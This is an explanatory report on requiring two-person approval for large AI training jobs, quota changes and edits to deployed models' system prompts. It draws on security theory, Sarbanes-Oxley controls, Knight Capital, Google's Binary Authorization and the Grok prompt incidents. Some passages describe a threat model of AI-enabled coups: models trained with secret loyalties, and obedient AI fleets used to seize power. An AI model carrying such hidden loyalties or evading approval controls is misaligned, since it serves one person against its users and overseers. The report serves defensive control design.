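# Multi-party approval for large compute jobs and production changes at AI companies

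## What multi-party approval is and why AI companies might need it

Multi-party approval is a rule that an action takes effect only after at least one authorised person other than the requester agrees to it. It is also called dual authorization or two-person control. Banks and nuclear forces have used versions of it for generations, and ordinary office software now includes it. Google's *Introducing more granular controls for multi-party approvals for sensitive admin actions* (2025) describes a setting, available since 2024, that requires an administrator of a company's accounts to get another administrator's consent before changing such things as how employees log in.

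At an AI company, a multi-party approval rule would stop any one person from starting a very large computation, taking over a large share of the company's chips, or altering a model already in use. Its effectiveness in practice would depend largely on whether the software running the company's machines blocked these actions until a second person approved them.

### Runs, clusters and deployments

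A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers to improve its outputs. An inference run uses a finished model, whether to answer one user's question or to process a batch of millions of prompts. Both run on a cluster, a large group of AI chips linked so that they can work on the same problem. Staff submit programs to the cluster as compute jobs, and software called the scheduler decides which jobs run, when, and on which machines. A quota is the amount of cluster capacity that a team or project may use without asking again.

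The size of a job is usually measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, so a job that holds 4,096 chips for two days uses 196,608 GPU-hours.

Model weights are the numbers that a training run produces. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, which makes the weights the most valuable files an AI company owns. Deployment means making a model available for use, whether by the public, paying customers or the company's own staff. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first, where outsiders can see very little.

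### Requester, approver and enforcement point

The engineer who submits the 196,608-GPU-hour job is the requester. The approver is a different person, with authority over such jobs, who reads what the job is for and agrees or refuses. The enforcement point is the software, here the scheduler or a check that runs before it, that holds the job until it finds a valid approval on record.

Approvers need the skill to judge a request and the freedom to refuse it. In its control for system changes, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, the US standards body NIST expects both people authorising a change to be able to judge whether it correctly implements what the organisation approved. In their chapter *Design for Least Privilege*, Google engineers Barrett, Joyner and colleagues (2020) warn that a system in which nobody can comfortably say no to a manager "is of little value".

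An enforcement point works only if people cannot bypass it. For example, Google's engineers configure a sensitive system to accept commands only from a proxy, an intermediate machine that checks the sender's permissions, applies the multi-party rule and logs the request. If the system also accepted commands directly, people could skip the proxy's checks.

A company can instead write the rule in a policy and trust people to follow it. Pedersen (2017), in *Two-Person Control*, a history for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, distinguishes this "human" implementation from an "engineered" one, and describes an 1855 theft in which the engineered control worked but the human one failed. A British railway was carrying gold worth £12,000 in safes with two different locks. By Pedersen's account, it kept one key in London and the other at the port of Folkestone so that nobody could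 open the safes on the train. But an insider gave the thieves a wax impression of one key, and a railway employee at Folkestone kept the other in an unlocked cupboard. Software that requires two approvals likewise depends on how carefully the company guards the two sets of credentials. A rule that exists only on paper is weaker still, because it doesn't stop anyone who intends to break it.

### The principle in computer security

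Computer scientists took up the two-key idea in the 1970s. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) listed eight design principles for protecting stored information. One was "separation of privilege", which holds that, where feasible, a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that different people or organisations can hold the two keys, so a single mishap, trick or disloyal keyholder is not enough to open the lock. They credited R. Needham with pointing out the principle's relevance to computers in 1973.

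Two other principles on the list set requirements for the enforcement point. Under "complete mediation", a system checks every access to every object, including during recovery and maintenance. An admission check, the test a job must pass before the scheduler starts it, therefore has to cover jobs that restart after a failure as well as new ones. Under "fail-safe defaults", the system refuses access unless it finds grounds to permit it. A mistake in such a system tends to block legitimate work, so somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a system that permits by default lets through access it should have refused and may go unnoticed.

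Saltzer and Schroeder also saw that access depends on who can change permissions. To find out whether a user, O'Hara in their example, could reach a file, one has to check whether O'Hara has access now, can change who has access, or can change who may make that change. An AI company has the same problem. It might set an approval threshold, the job size above which another person must agree, but an administrator who can raise the threshold alone can bypass the rule, so changes to the rule also need a second person's approval.

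A company might consider keeping good records instead of requiring multi-party approval. Saltzer and Schroeder called this approach "compromise recording" and compared it to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet. A thief can still break in, but the next user will see the damage. They noted that computer systems rarely relied on this approach because discovery is hard to guarantee when a clever attacker can undo the damage and alter the records.

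The case for stopping a bad action beforehand is stronger when the action is harder to reverse. An AI company can withdraw a bad change to a chatbot's instructions in minutes, although users will have seen the results. If it discovers an unauthorised training run after the run has finished, the model already exists and somebody may have copied the weights.

Preventive controls sometimes need exceptions. Google has what Barrett et al. call a "breakglass" mechanism, which lets employees bypass authorization completely in an emergency, and their colleagues review its use afterwards. Barrett et al. warn that without a culture of careful auditing, these reviews become a formality and emergency access becomes routine.

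The second strand of theory came from accounting. In a 1987 paper, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that military computer security had concentrated on secrecy, while businesses cared more about keeping fraud and error out of their records. Businesses had long used separation of duty to guard against both. One employee orders the goods, another records their arrival and a third authorises payment, so a false invoice gets paid only if several people cooperate or are careless. Clark and Wilson wanted computers to enforce this division. Their basic rule was that whoever certifies a procedure for changing data may not also run it. The paper prompted a workshop that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. American public companies now apply the same division to their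 financial systems under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

Saltzer and Schroeder's two keys protect a single action, whereas separation of duties divides a whole process among different people. An AI company could use both, with one person writing the training code, another approving the run and a third releasing the model.

### What one person might do

The most serious argument for such controls comes from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. The paper argues that even dictators have so far needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that did the same work and obeyed one person would remove that limit on power.

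Two of the routes to power that Forethought describes involve an AI company. In one, a few executives gain exclusive access to the most capable systems, perhaps on grounds of security, and set millions of copies to work on weapons design, hacking or political strategy. In the other, someone trains a model with a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve its users while advancing one person's interests. A chief executive who had replaced most employees with obedient AI systems could order them to build that loyalty into the next generation of models. That generation would pass the loyalty on to later models, and eventually an army would be using them.

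Both routes need the cluster, because running millions of copies takes a great deal of inference capacity and instilling a loyalty takes training. Forethought suggests that projects using large amounts of compute could require sign-off from more people and a deeper review, because they carry a greater risk of producing secret loyalties that others cannot detect, or powerful models without guardrails. It also recommends separation of duties, with different human teams controlling different stages of development even after AI can do all the work, and review by several people of all code used in model development. Security also has to be robust against senior executives, because they may hold or demand the permissions they would need.

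The scenario depends on AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber offence. The April 2025 paper that describes it says all its risk factors depend on capabilities "much more advanced than they are today". It also says that a leader determined to gain power could remove many of the safeguards. But it argues that many such people are opportunists who would act only if they already had the means, and that dismantling an established control gives others a chance to object. This is a reasonable conjecture about human behaviour, but it has not been tested directly, and it is weakest where the leader can dismiss the approvers.

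Staff often fine-tune models, which means training an existing model a little further. Forethought points out that any fine-tuning run could produce a model that acts against its original specification. Many of these runs are too small for a threshold based on job size to catch, so the company also needs controls on who can access the weights and on what gets deployed.

Multi-party approval also guards against more ordinary dangers, such as mistakes and stolen credentials, which do not depend on any forecast about AI. A second reader may catch a mistyped command before it takes a service down or ties up thousands of chips for a week. An attacker who has taken over one engineer's account still has to compromise a second person or devise a change that survives review. Barrett and colleagues caution that approvers in a large organisation usually work on near-identical company machines, so whoever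 can break into one may be able to break into several. Google addresses this for its riskiest operations by requiring a further confirmation from a separate, hardened phone.

AI companies also face the risk of sabotage, and of theft by insiders or through them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies. It warns that an adversary who can tamper with training or deployment artifacts may make a company's public safeguards irrelevant. Less serious interference can still embarrass a company, as unauthorised changes to the instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok did in 2025.

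Limits on what employees can do alone work whether the person is malicious, has lost control of an account, or received access by accident, so the company does not need to know which of these it is facing. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, which describes the check Google applies to software before it runs, makes this point.

### From access to actions

In July 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposed that the whole industry adopt the practice. Its *Frontier Model Security* called for "two-party control" over all systems involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models, the most capable models of their day. Nobody would have standing access to production-critical environments. An employee who needed access would ask a coworker, give a business reason and get it for a limited time. Anthropic noted that large technology companies already worked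 this way and argued that young AI companies could too. It said it was still implementing the controls itself.

The proposal governs access to the production environment. A coworker who grants someone two hours of access may know little about what that person will do there. Barrett and colleagues recommend approving specific actions where possible, because the second person can then be much more confident about what they are authorising. Broad approvals remain useful for unusual work that has no workflow of its own. However, multi-party controls are still commonly described in terms of access. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) used public documents to assemble a plausible picture of a generic frontier AI company, and the security measures it assumed included "multi-party access for the most sensitive assets". This assumption doesn't prove what any particular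 company does, and it leaves open whether a person with legitimate access to the cluster can start an enormous job alone.

Closing that gap means requiring approval for launching a large job, moving a large amount of cluster capacity between uses, and changing a deployed model. These actions can go through different software, so each needs its own enforcement point. If the scheduler requires approval only for jobs that exceed a quota, an administrator who can raise the quota without approval can bypass the check, so quota changes need approval too. Neither check covers edits to a deployed model's instructions, which may not require a new compute job.

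## Change controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as a model

Because of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, American public companies already have a procedure for changing their accounting systems in which one employee requests a change, another approves it and a third puts it into use. Congress passed the Act after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies. An AI company could copy much of this procedure for training runs and model changes, although the Act has a different purpose, which is to keep companies' financial statements accurate.

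Section 302 of the Act requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to sign a certification with each annual and quarterly report. They certify, among other things, that to their knowledge the report contains no material untruth and that it discloses significant changes in the company's internal controls. Section 404, reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 7262*, requires each annual report to state that management is responsible for adequate controls over financial reporting, and to give management's assessment of how effective those controls were at the end of the year. The company's outside auditor must then give its own opinion, called an attestation. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §7262*, the attestation requirement does not apply to "emerging growth companies", a category for newer public companies, or to companies below certain size and reporting thresholds.

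Auditors do this work under *AS 2201* (2007), a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Act created to supervise them.

### Why an accounting law reaches computer systems

If a program calculates the interest on a million loans, nobody checks all million results by hand. The accounts are then only as reliable as the program and the company's control over who can alter it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American securities markets, made this connection in its guidance for managers. Automated controls, the SEC (2007) explained, often depend on "IT general controls", which govern how a company builds, changes and runs its software as a whole. They usually fall into four families:

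- **Access to programs and data** covers who can read or alter the software and the records in it.
- **Program changes** covers how staff request, test, approve and install alterations to existing software.
- **Program development** covers how the company builds or buys new systems and moves old records into them.
- **Computer operations** covers the daily running of the systems, including scheduled jobs, backups and recovery from failures.

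The families depend on each other. Approval of program changes achieves little unless access controls keep developers from writing directly to the live system.

### One change, from ticket to audit

Suppose a lender's ledger calculates daily interest using a 360-day year, but its loan contracts specify 365 days. On $1 billion of loans at 6%, the ledger would record about $60.83 million of interest over a year instead of $60 million. A typical company would correct the error roughly as follows, though neither the Act nor AS 2201 prescribes the exact steps.

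The accountant requesting the change opens a ticket that describes the error and cites the contracts. A developer writes the new formula in a separate copy of the ledger. A tester runs last month's loans through both versions and checks some of the results by hand. The manager responsible for the ledger reads the ticket and the test results and approves that exact version of the code. A release engineer then installs it. The developer cannot write to the live ledger and the release engineer cannot edit the code, so neither can make a change to the live ledger alone.

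The auditor arrives months later and often begins with a walkthrough, following a single transaction through the company's systems until it appears in the financial records and questioning staff at the important steps. To test change control, the auditor might then take a list of every version installed that year, choose 25, and look for a ticket, a test result and an approval dated before the release. The auditor would also check that the developer, approver and release engineer were different people. The list should come from the live system, because changes made without a ticket will not appear in the ticketing records.

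The PCAOB ranks the ways an auditor can test a control by the strength of the evidence they produce. Asking staff produces the weakest evidence and is never enough alone. Watching them work is better, inspecting documents is better still, and independently repeating the control is usually the strongest test. An auditor also cannot conclude that a control works merely because the accounts contain no errors. Similarly, an AI company that has never discovered an unauthorised training run cannot conclude that its controls work, because perhaps nobody has tried to start one.

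Automated controls are easier to audit. If software blocks every release that lacks an approval, the auditor can test the block once and rely on that result in later years, provided that the surrounding IT controls remain effective and the blocking mechanism hasn't changed. Google has automated some of its Sarbanes-Oxley checks for similar reasons. The PCAOB adds that an automated control may depend on data stored elsewhere, such as the table of rates used in an interest calculation. The approval threshold for compute jobs is also a stored setting, so an AI company should treat an edit to it as a program change.

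### How auditors grade a weak control

AS 2201 has three grades for problems with controls:

- A **deficiency** exists when a control's design or operation does not allow staff, in their normal work, to prevent or detect misstatements in time. The control may be missing or badly designed, or somebody may have failed to carry it out properly.
- A **significant deficiency** is less severe than a material weakness but important enough to deserve the attention of the people who oversee the company's financial reporting.
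- A **material weakness** is a deficiency, or a combination of them, that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company will not prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. A misstatement is material if it is large or important enough to matter to investors.

Failures of multi-party approval can fall under these definitions. The NC Treasurer, North Carolina's chief financial officer, cites failed dual authorization for large payments as an example of a well-designed control that does not operate.

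An auditor grades a deficiency by the misstatements it could allow, even if none has occurred. If developers can install their own code in the live ledger, the auditor may find a material weakness even if no developer has ever done so. Another control, such as a monthly comparison of recorded interest with customers' payments, can reduce the severity if it is precise enough to catch a material error. A single material weakness requires the auditor to issue an adverse opinion on the company's controls.

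This way of grading would suit an AI company. A permission that lets an engineer raise a quota alone would count as a deficiency from the day it exists, and the company need not wait for misuse before removing it.

### The same steps at an AI company

The table below applies the ledger procedure to three actions at an AI company. The prompt in the last column is the system prompt, the standing instructions a deployed model receives before a user's message.

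| Step | Ledger change | Training launch | Quota change | Prompt change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Ticket describes the error and the new formula | Request gives the purpose, code version, data, chips and hours | Request gives the team, extra capacity, reason and end date | Ticket shows the old and new wording and the reason |
| Test | Tester runs old loans through both versions | Team makes a short trial run on a few chips | Staff work out which jobs could then start without further approval | Tester tries both versions on the same set of conversations |
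| Approval | Ledger's manager approves the exact version | Someone outside the project approves the run and its limits | Someone outside the team that gains capacity approves the figure | Someone other than the writer approves the exact text |
| Release | Release engineer installs the approved version | Scheduler starts the job only if it matches the approval | Quota system applies only the approved figure | Deployment system installs only the approved text |
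| Later check | Auditor samples installed versions | Reviewer compares the jobs that ran with the approvals | Reviewer compares the quota history with the approvals | Reviewer compares the live prompt with the approved text |

The test for a training launch is the weakest entry because nobody knows the correct result of a research run in advance. A tester can calculate the correct interest on a loan, and accounting rules define what the company's statements should show, but researchers start a run to find out what will happen. A short trial can show that the code works but may reveal little about what the full-sized model can do, so approval to train should not count as approval to deploy the result. The approver can still check that the request is complete, that the code matches the stated purpose and that the size is justified.

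The later check on research runs is also weaker. An outside auditor of financial controls must be independent of the company and must report material weaknesses in writing to management and to the audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts. If the company restricts the audit, the auditor must withdraw or decline to give an opinion. Even so, the PCAOB acknowledges that collusion or improper management override can defeat the controls. The Act gives no outsider a similar duty to examine who approved a research run, so the company's own staff would do the checking unless the company invited someone else in.

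Most controls on research computing also fall outside section 404. Under the SEC's guidance, managers need not evaluate IT controls that mainly serve the company's operations and have no bearing on financial reporting risks. The PCAOB's definition of internal control creates a partial exception, because it includes preventing or promptly detecting unauthorised use of assets that could materially affect the financial statements. But at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, a job of 196,608 GPU-hours costs about $590,000. A company with billions of dollars in revenue would probably consider that immaterial to its accounts, even if the job produced a dangerous model. An AI company would need to grade its control weaknesses by what the unapproved model or change could do.

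Financial auditing also tolerates some failure. It aims for reasonable assurance, and an individual control can count as effective despite occasional deviations. The auditor's opinion describes the controls at the end of the year, so a company can still receive a clean opinion if it repairs a broken control early enough for the auditor to test the repaired one. This tolerance makes more sense for accounts, which a company can correct and reissue, than for an unauthorised training run, which is harder to undo. An AI company should check every large job before it starts and use sampling to test whether that check works.

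### Who gets an outside audit, and what it costs

AI companies are beginning to come under the Act. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for a planned stock market listing, identifies the company as a "non-accelerated filer". Such companies are exempt from the auditor's attestation under section 404, but not from management's assessment.

In May 2026 the SEC proposed widening the exemption. In a letter opposing the proposal in its current form, the law professor Georgiev (2026) writes that about 1,600 companies would no longer need the attestation, 58% of those that now provide one. A company would also have to report publicly for 60 months before the requirement applied, whatever its size. One of Georgiev's examples of a company that would become exempt is the energy business GE Vernova, whose publicly traded shares were worth $144 billion. Under such a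 rule, a newly listed AI company could go five years without an auditor's opinion even on its financial controls.

Under the proposal, American accounting firms could lose more than $400 million in fees, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026). Spread over 1,600 companies, that is about $250,000 each, which is a rough estimate of what the attestation costs. It excludes the time that companies' own employees spend operating and documenting the controls. Critics have long considered the burden too heavy for small and medium-sized companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*.

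The SEC argues mainly that lower costs would lead more companies to go public and stay public. Georgiev calls the evidence for this "mixed at best" and cites studies that attribute the decline in small listings mainly to other causes, including the preferences of institutional investors. Because this dispute is about the number of public companies, it does not settle how many errors or frauds the controls prevent, which is the benefit an AI company would want to weigh against the cost.

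### Knight Capital's missing second review

A failure at the brokerage firm Knight Capital shows what can happen when nobody checks a software release. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, its software made mistaken trades for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million on them, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

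The software, called SMARS, took customers' orders and divided each into smaller ones that it sent to the market. In late July, Knight began installing new code on the eight servers that ran SMARS, but a technician missed one. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg afterward.

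The new code reused a signal that had once activated Power Peg. On the morning of August 1, seven servers processed the signal correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg and kept sending orders without registering that the customers' orders had already been filled. SMARS generated 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

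Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to review the installation, and nobody reviewed it. The SEC concluded that "a simple double-check" could have revealed the missed server and averted the disaster. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. It agreed to pay $12 million, the SEC (2013) announced.

The SEC's conclusion is plausible, but it depends on what the second technician would have checked. The new code worked on the seven servers that had it, so someone who reviewed only the code might have approved it. To find the problem, a reviewer would have had to compare all eight servers with the approved version. Software can make this comparison every time, and an AI company could use such software to confirm that every server running a model has the approved system prompt.

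### Limits that stop orders automatically

The SEC brought the Knight case under its Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), which it adopted in November 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct access to stock exchanges to have controls reasonably designed to block certain orders before they reach the market. These include orders that would take a customer or the whole firm past a preset credit or capital limit, orders that appear to be duplicates, and orders that exceed sensible limits on price or size, either individually or over a short period.

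These limits closely resemble those a scheduler could apply to compute jobs. A capital limit for each customer works like a quota for each team, and a size limit on a single order works like an approval threshold for a single job. Counting orders over a short period works like an aggregation rule, which adds up related jobs before comparing their total with the threshold.

Knight had assigned a $2 million cap to the account where the unwanted positions accumulated, but had not connected the cap to the software that sent orders, so it could not stop them. Knight's main monitoring tool displayed positions only after the trades had happened, produced no automatic alerts and did not show the limits. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but the orders continued. A cluster dashboard that shows a team exceeding its quota has the same weakness if the scheduler keeps starting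 the team's jobs.

The location of the controls also mattered. Knight had controls on orders before they entered SMARS, but the error arose inside SMARS, as it turned each order into many. The SEC therefore faulted Knight for lacking adequate controls at the last point before orders reached the market. For compute jobs, the corresponding point is the scheduler. If requests are checked only in the tool that researchers use to submit their work, one modest request could be approved and the thousands of jobs that the tool then creates could go unchecked.

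The Market Access Rule also requires the chief executive to certify each year that the controls comply. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certification that mistakenly stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply. Eight senior employees had already signed a report with a similar error. These signatures offered little protection because the reviews behind them had never covered the possibility that SMARS might malfunction.

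Knight's software should have stopped at its capital limit, but a company will sometimes want a very large training run to go ahead. Unlike the trading limits, a scheduler must therefore be able to verify a second person's approval and keep the job within the approved terms. For example, a job approved for 4,096 chips over two days should not be able to run for two weeks.

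## Making the deployment system refuse unreviewed changes

Knight Capital had no rule requiring a second person to review a release. The AI company xAI had a review process for changes to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, but in May 2025 a change bypassed that process and reached users.

In a similar incident in February, an employee added an instruction that Grok should "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", according to Nolan's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee* (2025). Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said the employee had thought the change would help and had not asked anyone at the company to confirm it. Several users spotted the new line because xAI let them read Grok's system prompt, and the company removed it. Babuschkin said this showed the system was working as it should. However, Grok was already using the altered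 prompt when users found the change, and nothing in his account suggests that xAI's software had checked for a second person's approval.

The May change took effect at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, in the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on the social network X. It directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to an xAI statement that VentureBeat reproduced. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or video games. Grok also raised the subject with the computer scientist Jen Golbeck after she posted a photo from a dog show, Newsday (2025) reported. xAI acknowledged that the change had bypassed its code review process for prompts.

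xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks to prevent employees from modifying the prompt without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. In its statement, the company did not name the person responsible, give the exact wording of the change, or explain how the change got past review.

Without that explanation, outsiders cannot be sure what failed. The most likely cause is that the system supplying prompts to Grok accepted new text without checking for an approval, so people could skip the required review. But someone might have deceived a reviewer or used a reviewer's account, and a stricter release system would not have stopped that. Of xAI's three promised measures, only the additional checks could prevent another such change, since publication and monitoring help people notice one after it is live.

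Publishing the prompts also proved unreliable. On July 7, an update to other code that Grok depended on added outdated instructions to its prompt, and they stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Grok posted antisemitic remarks. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noted that a sentence xAI blamed for the episode had never appeared in its published prompts, and urged the company to update those prompts automatically with each deployment instead of by hand. A check that covered only the main prompt file could have missed the July change too, because the instructions came from other code.

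### How Google checks a job before it starts

Google's Binary Authorization for Borg enforces review in the release system itself. Borg schedules and runs hundreds of thousands of jobs across Google's clusters. The check is meant to stop anyone acting alone from accessing users' data. Google last updated its description of the check in May 2024, so some details may have changed.

An engineer who wants to change how a Google service stores users' search histories submits the new code to a central repository, where at least one other engineer must approve it. The owners of the system that the code belongs to must also approve it.

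A build system then turns the source code into a program. It works in a locked-down environment, separate from the employees who request the builds, and prevents one build from influencing another. It also produces provenance, a signed certificate that lists the source code, the other software that went into the program, the build settings and a cryptographic hash of the finished program. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file's contents. If anyone alters the program later, its hash will no longer match the one in the certificate.

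The finished program will run under a service identity, which resembles an employee's account and determines which databases and other services the program can use. The team that owns the service writes a policy for that identity. By default, the policy has three requirements:

- Google must be able to trace the program back to source code that people can read, which it keeps for at least 18 months.
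- The code must come from a specified location in the repository. This generally means that another engineer has reviewed it.
- Any configuration supplied at launch must go through the same review as code.

The configuration requirement matters because people can change what a program does without touching its code. Engineers often start programs with command-line flags, options that might switch off a filter or select a different database. Under Google's default policy, nobody can modify these flags without review. Similarly, a few new words in a chatbot's system prompt can change its answers while the program and the weights stay the same.

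The policy is code, so an engineer who wants to loosen it also needs a reviewer for that change. This addresses Saltzer and Schroeder's worry about people who cannot open a file but can change who may open it.

When the engineer asks Borg to start the new version, Borg's central controller checks with Binary Authorization whether the job meets the policy. This check applies even if the engineer has permission to deploy the service. If the job passes, the controller starts it and gives it the cryptographic credentials that prove its identity to other services. Because only jobs that pass the check get these credentials, a program that bypassed it could not identify itself to the database holding the search histories.

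At least once a day, Google's system compares running jobs with the latest version of their policies. This can reveal a job that no longer complies or one that someone started in an emergency. The system then notifies the service's owners but does not stop the job, so an unreviewed program can keep running until they act.

As with Google's breakglass mechanism, engineers can override the check in an emergency, including when Binary Authorization itself has failed. They must give a reason, which the system logs with a reference to a snapshot of the code. The system also alerts the service's owners and Google's central security team. The override still lets one person act alone for a while. An AI company could narrow it for deployed models by letting a lone engineer restore an earlier approved version but not install a new one. Restoring an earlier version would have been enough to undo either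 of the Grok prompt changes.

Google's description is good evidence that a very large company can run such a check on its everyday releases. It is weaker evidence of how much misuse the check prevents, because it includes no figures for how many deployments the system has blocked or how often engineers override it.

### Where Google relaxes the rule

Services without access to sensitive data can have looser policies or none. A few others can opt out of the check at launch with adequate justification. Outside developers' changes to the open-source code Google uses often don't get the same review, although Google verifies that importing the code is appropriate.

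Google makes another exception that matters more for AI companies. It says human review before deployment does not suit some kinds of work, notably iterative development of machine-learning code. It uses other controls to compensate but does not describe them.

At an AI company, this exception could cover much of researchers' daily work. A researcher may change a training script 20 times in an afternoon to see which version learns fastest. If a colleague had to approve every edit, the work would slow down or the colleague would start approving edits without reading them. The company could instead let experimental jobs run unreviewed code under identities that cannot alter deployed models or the systems serving them. A second person would have to approve any model before it moved from research into use. Very large experiments would still need approval because of their size, and the scheduler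 would enforce that requirement.

An AI company would also need a different test for which services to protect. Google's policies require the check for services that can reach user data or other sensitive information. That rule might exempt a chatbot with no access to private records, even though its answers could mislead millions of people. The company should also consider how many people or other systems rely on a model, and what they use it for.

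### SLSA's levels for builds and source code

Google put the main ideas behind its system into an open specification called Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA, pronounced "salsa"). Companies can use it to describe how well they protect software from when a programmer writes it to when it runs. The current version, 1.2, came out in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025).

The SLSA specification has two sets of levels. The Build levels cover how a company turns source code into a finished program, and the Source levels cover how it manages changes to that code.

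| Level | Build | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance exists, but people can easily forge it | The organisation uses a version control system, which stores each version of the code |
| 2 | A hosted build platform signs the provenance, which protects against tampering after the build | The system preserves the full history and records who made each change and when |
| 3 | A hardened platform also protects against tampering during the build | The system continuously enforces the organisation's own rules for changes |
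| 4 | None | Two trusted people must agree to every change to protected code |

A company needs high levels in both columns. At Build level 3 and Source level 1, it would know which code had produced a program but not whether a second person had read that code. At Source level 4 and Build level 1, two people would have approved the code, but someone could still substitute a different program. The attackers who compromised the software company SolarWinds inserted malicious behaviour during the build, so even careful review of the source code would not have found it.

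An AI company could directly copy several details of the two-person requirement at Source level 4. Approval applies to the final version, so if the author edits the code during the review, somebody must review the edits too. Approval also applies only in a particular context, so a prompt that a colleague approved for an internal test would need another approval before it went to the public. The company must show reviewers clearly what will change. It may exempt trusted automated tools if no one person can control the tool or its code, but this exemption raises harder questions when the tool is an AI agent.

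Administrators are a weak point because they may be able to switch a rule off, make a change and switch it back on. SLSA advises holding administrators to the same controls as everyone else and requiring review of changes to the controls themselves. Version 1.2 also calls for tracking whether a control has operated without interruption. If someone disables it and adds code while it is off, the record of continuous enforcement has to restart from a later revision of the code, so anyone who checks can see the gap.

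Exemptions by file type also need care. In one of SLSA's examples, a company does not require two-person review for documentation, so someone can submit a harmful program disguised as a help file. Removing the exemption prevents this. The example is especially relevant to AI companies because a system prompt is plain text and can look just like documentation.

SLSA recommends checking signed evidence about each program. The alternative is to set permissions so that only the official release system can install anything, and then to assume that whatever is running came through it. SLSA rejects this approach because such permissions are "almost impossible to get right and keep right". For Grok, checking signed evidence would mean that the servers refused any prompt without a valid record of its review, whichever tool or account had delivered it.

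SLSA's levels show only whether a program came from the expected code through the expected process. They do not measure the quality of the code, and SLSA cannot protect users from a company that deliberately produces harmful software.

### Tying an approval to a model's files

An approval that reads "deploy the new support model" does not identify the files, which allows confusion or abuse. A company can fix this by attaching the approval to the files' hashes.

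SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a hash of 64 characters. The hash of the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop at the end changes the beginning to ef537f25, and the rest of the hash changes too. There is no publicly known practical way to make a second file with the same hash as an approved one.

To deploy a model, the requester would create a manifest, a short file listing the hashes of the weights, the system prompt, the settings and the program that runs the model. The settings might include which tools the model can use and which safety filters are active. The approver would sign the manifest with a cryptographic key that the requester cannot use. Before release, the deployment system would check the signature, recalculate the hashes from the actual files and refuse to continue if any differed.

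People cannot judge a model from its hash, so the approver also needs material they can read. For a prompt, the review tool should display the old and new wording and calculate the hash from exactly the text it displays. For weights, the approver will rely mostly on test results, so the test report should include the hash of the weights tested. Otherwise, the approver might read good results for one version and sign the manifest for another.

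Hashing the weights does not take long. If they occupy one terabyte and a machine can hash two gigabytes per second, the job takes a little over eight minutes. Twenty machines hashing equal parts of the file could finish in about 25 seconds, and the manifest would list the hash of each part.

Legitimate changes to the files are harder to handle. Companies often compress weights or convert them for a different type of chip, which changes the hash even if the model behaves almost identically. A company can make these changes before seeking approval, or have a protected build system make them and sign a record linking the new hash to the approved one. Compression can affect a model's answers, so the testers should examine the version that users will get.

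Some of the text a model receives, such as the date or web search results, also changes with every conversation, so nobody can approve all of it in advance. The company can instead approve the fixed wording and the code that adds the rest, which would bring changes like Grok's July update under review. A company can easily leave something out. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) cites Willison's finding that the system prompts Anthropic publishes did not include descriptions of the model's available tools. An approval should cover these descriptions because they can affect what the model does.

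### An example of a file altered after approval

Suppose an AI company runs a customer-service model for a shop. On Monday, an engineer requests approval for a new version whose system prompt lets the model grant refunds of up to $100. A colleague reads the prompt and the test results, and signs the manifest. On Tuesday, before the release, somebody edits the stored prompt to raise the limit to $1,000.

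The deployment system verifies the colleague's signature and then hashes the files. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash at release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4b7e19 | 4b7e19 | Match |
| System prompt | 91c2d8 | e05d37 | No match |
| Settings | a86f02 | a86f02 | Match |
| Program | 5d13c4 | 5d13c4 | Match |

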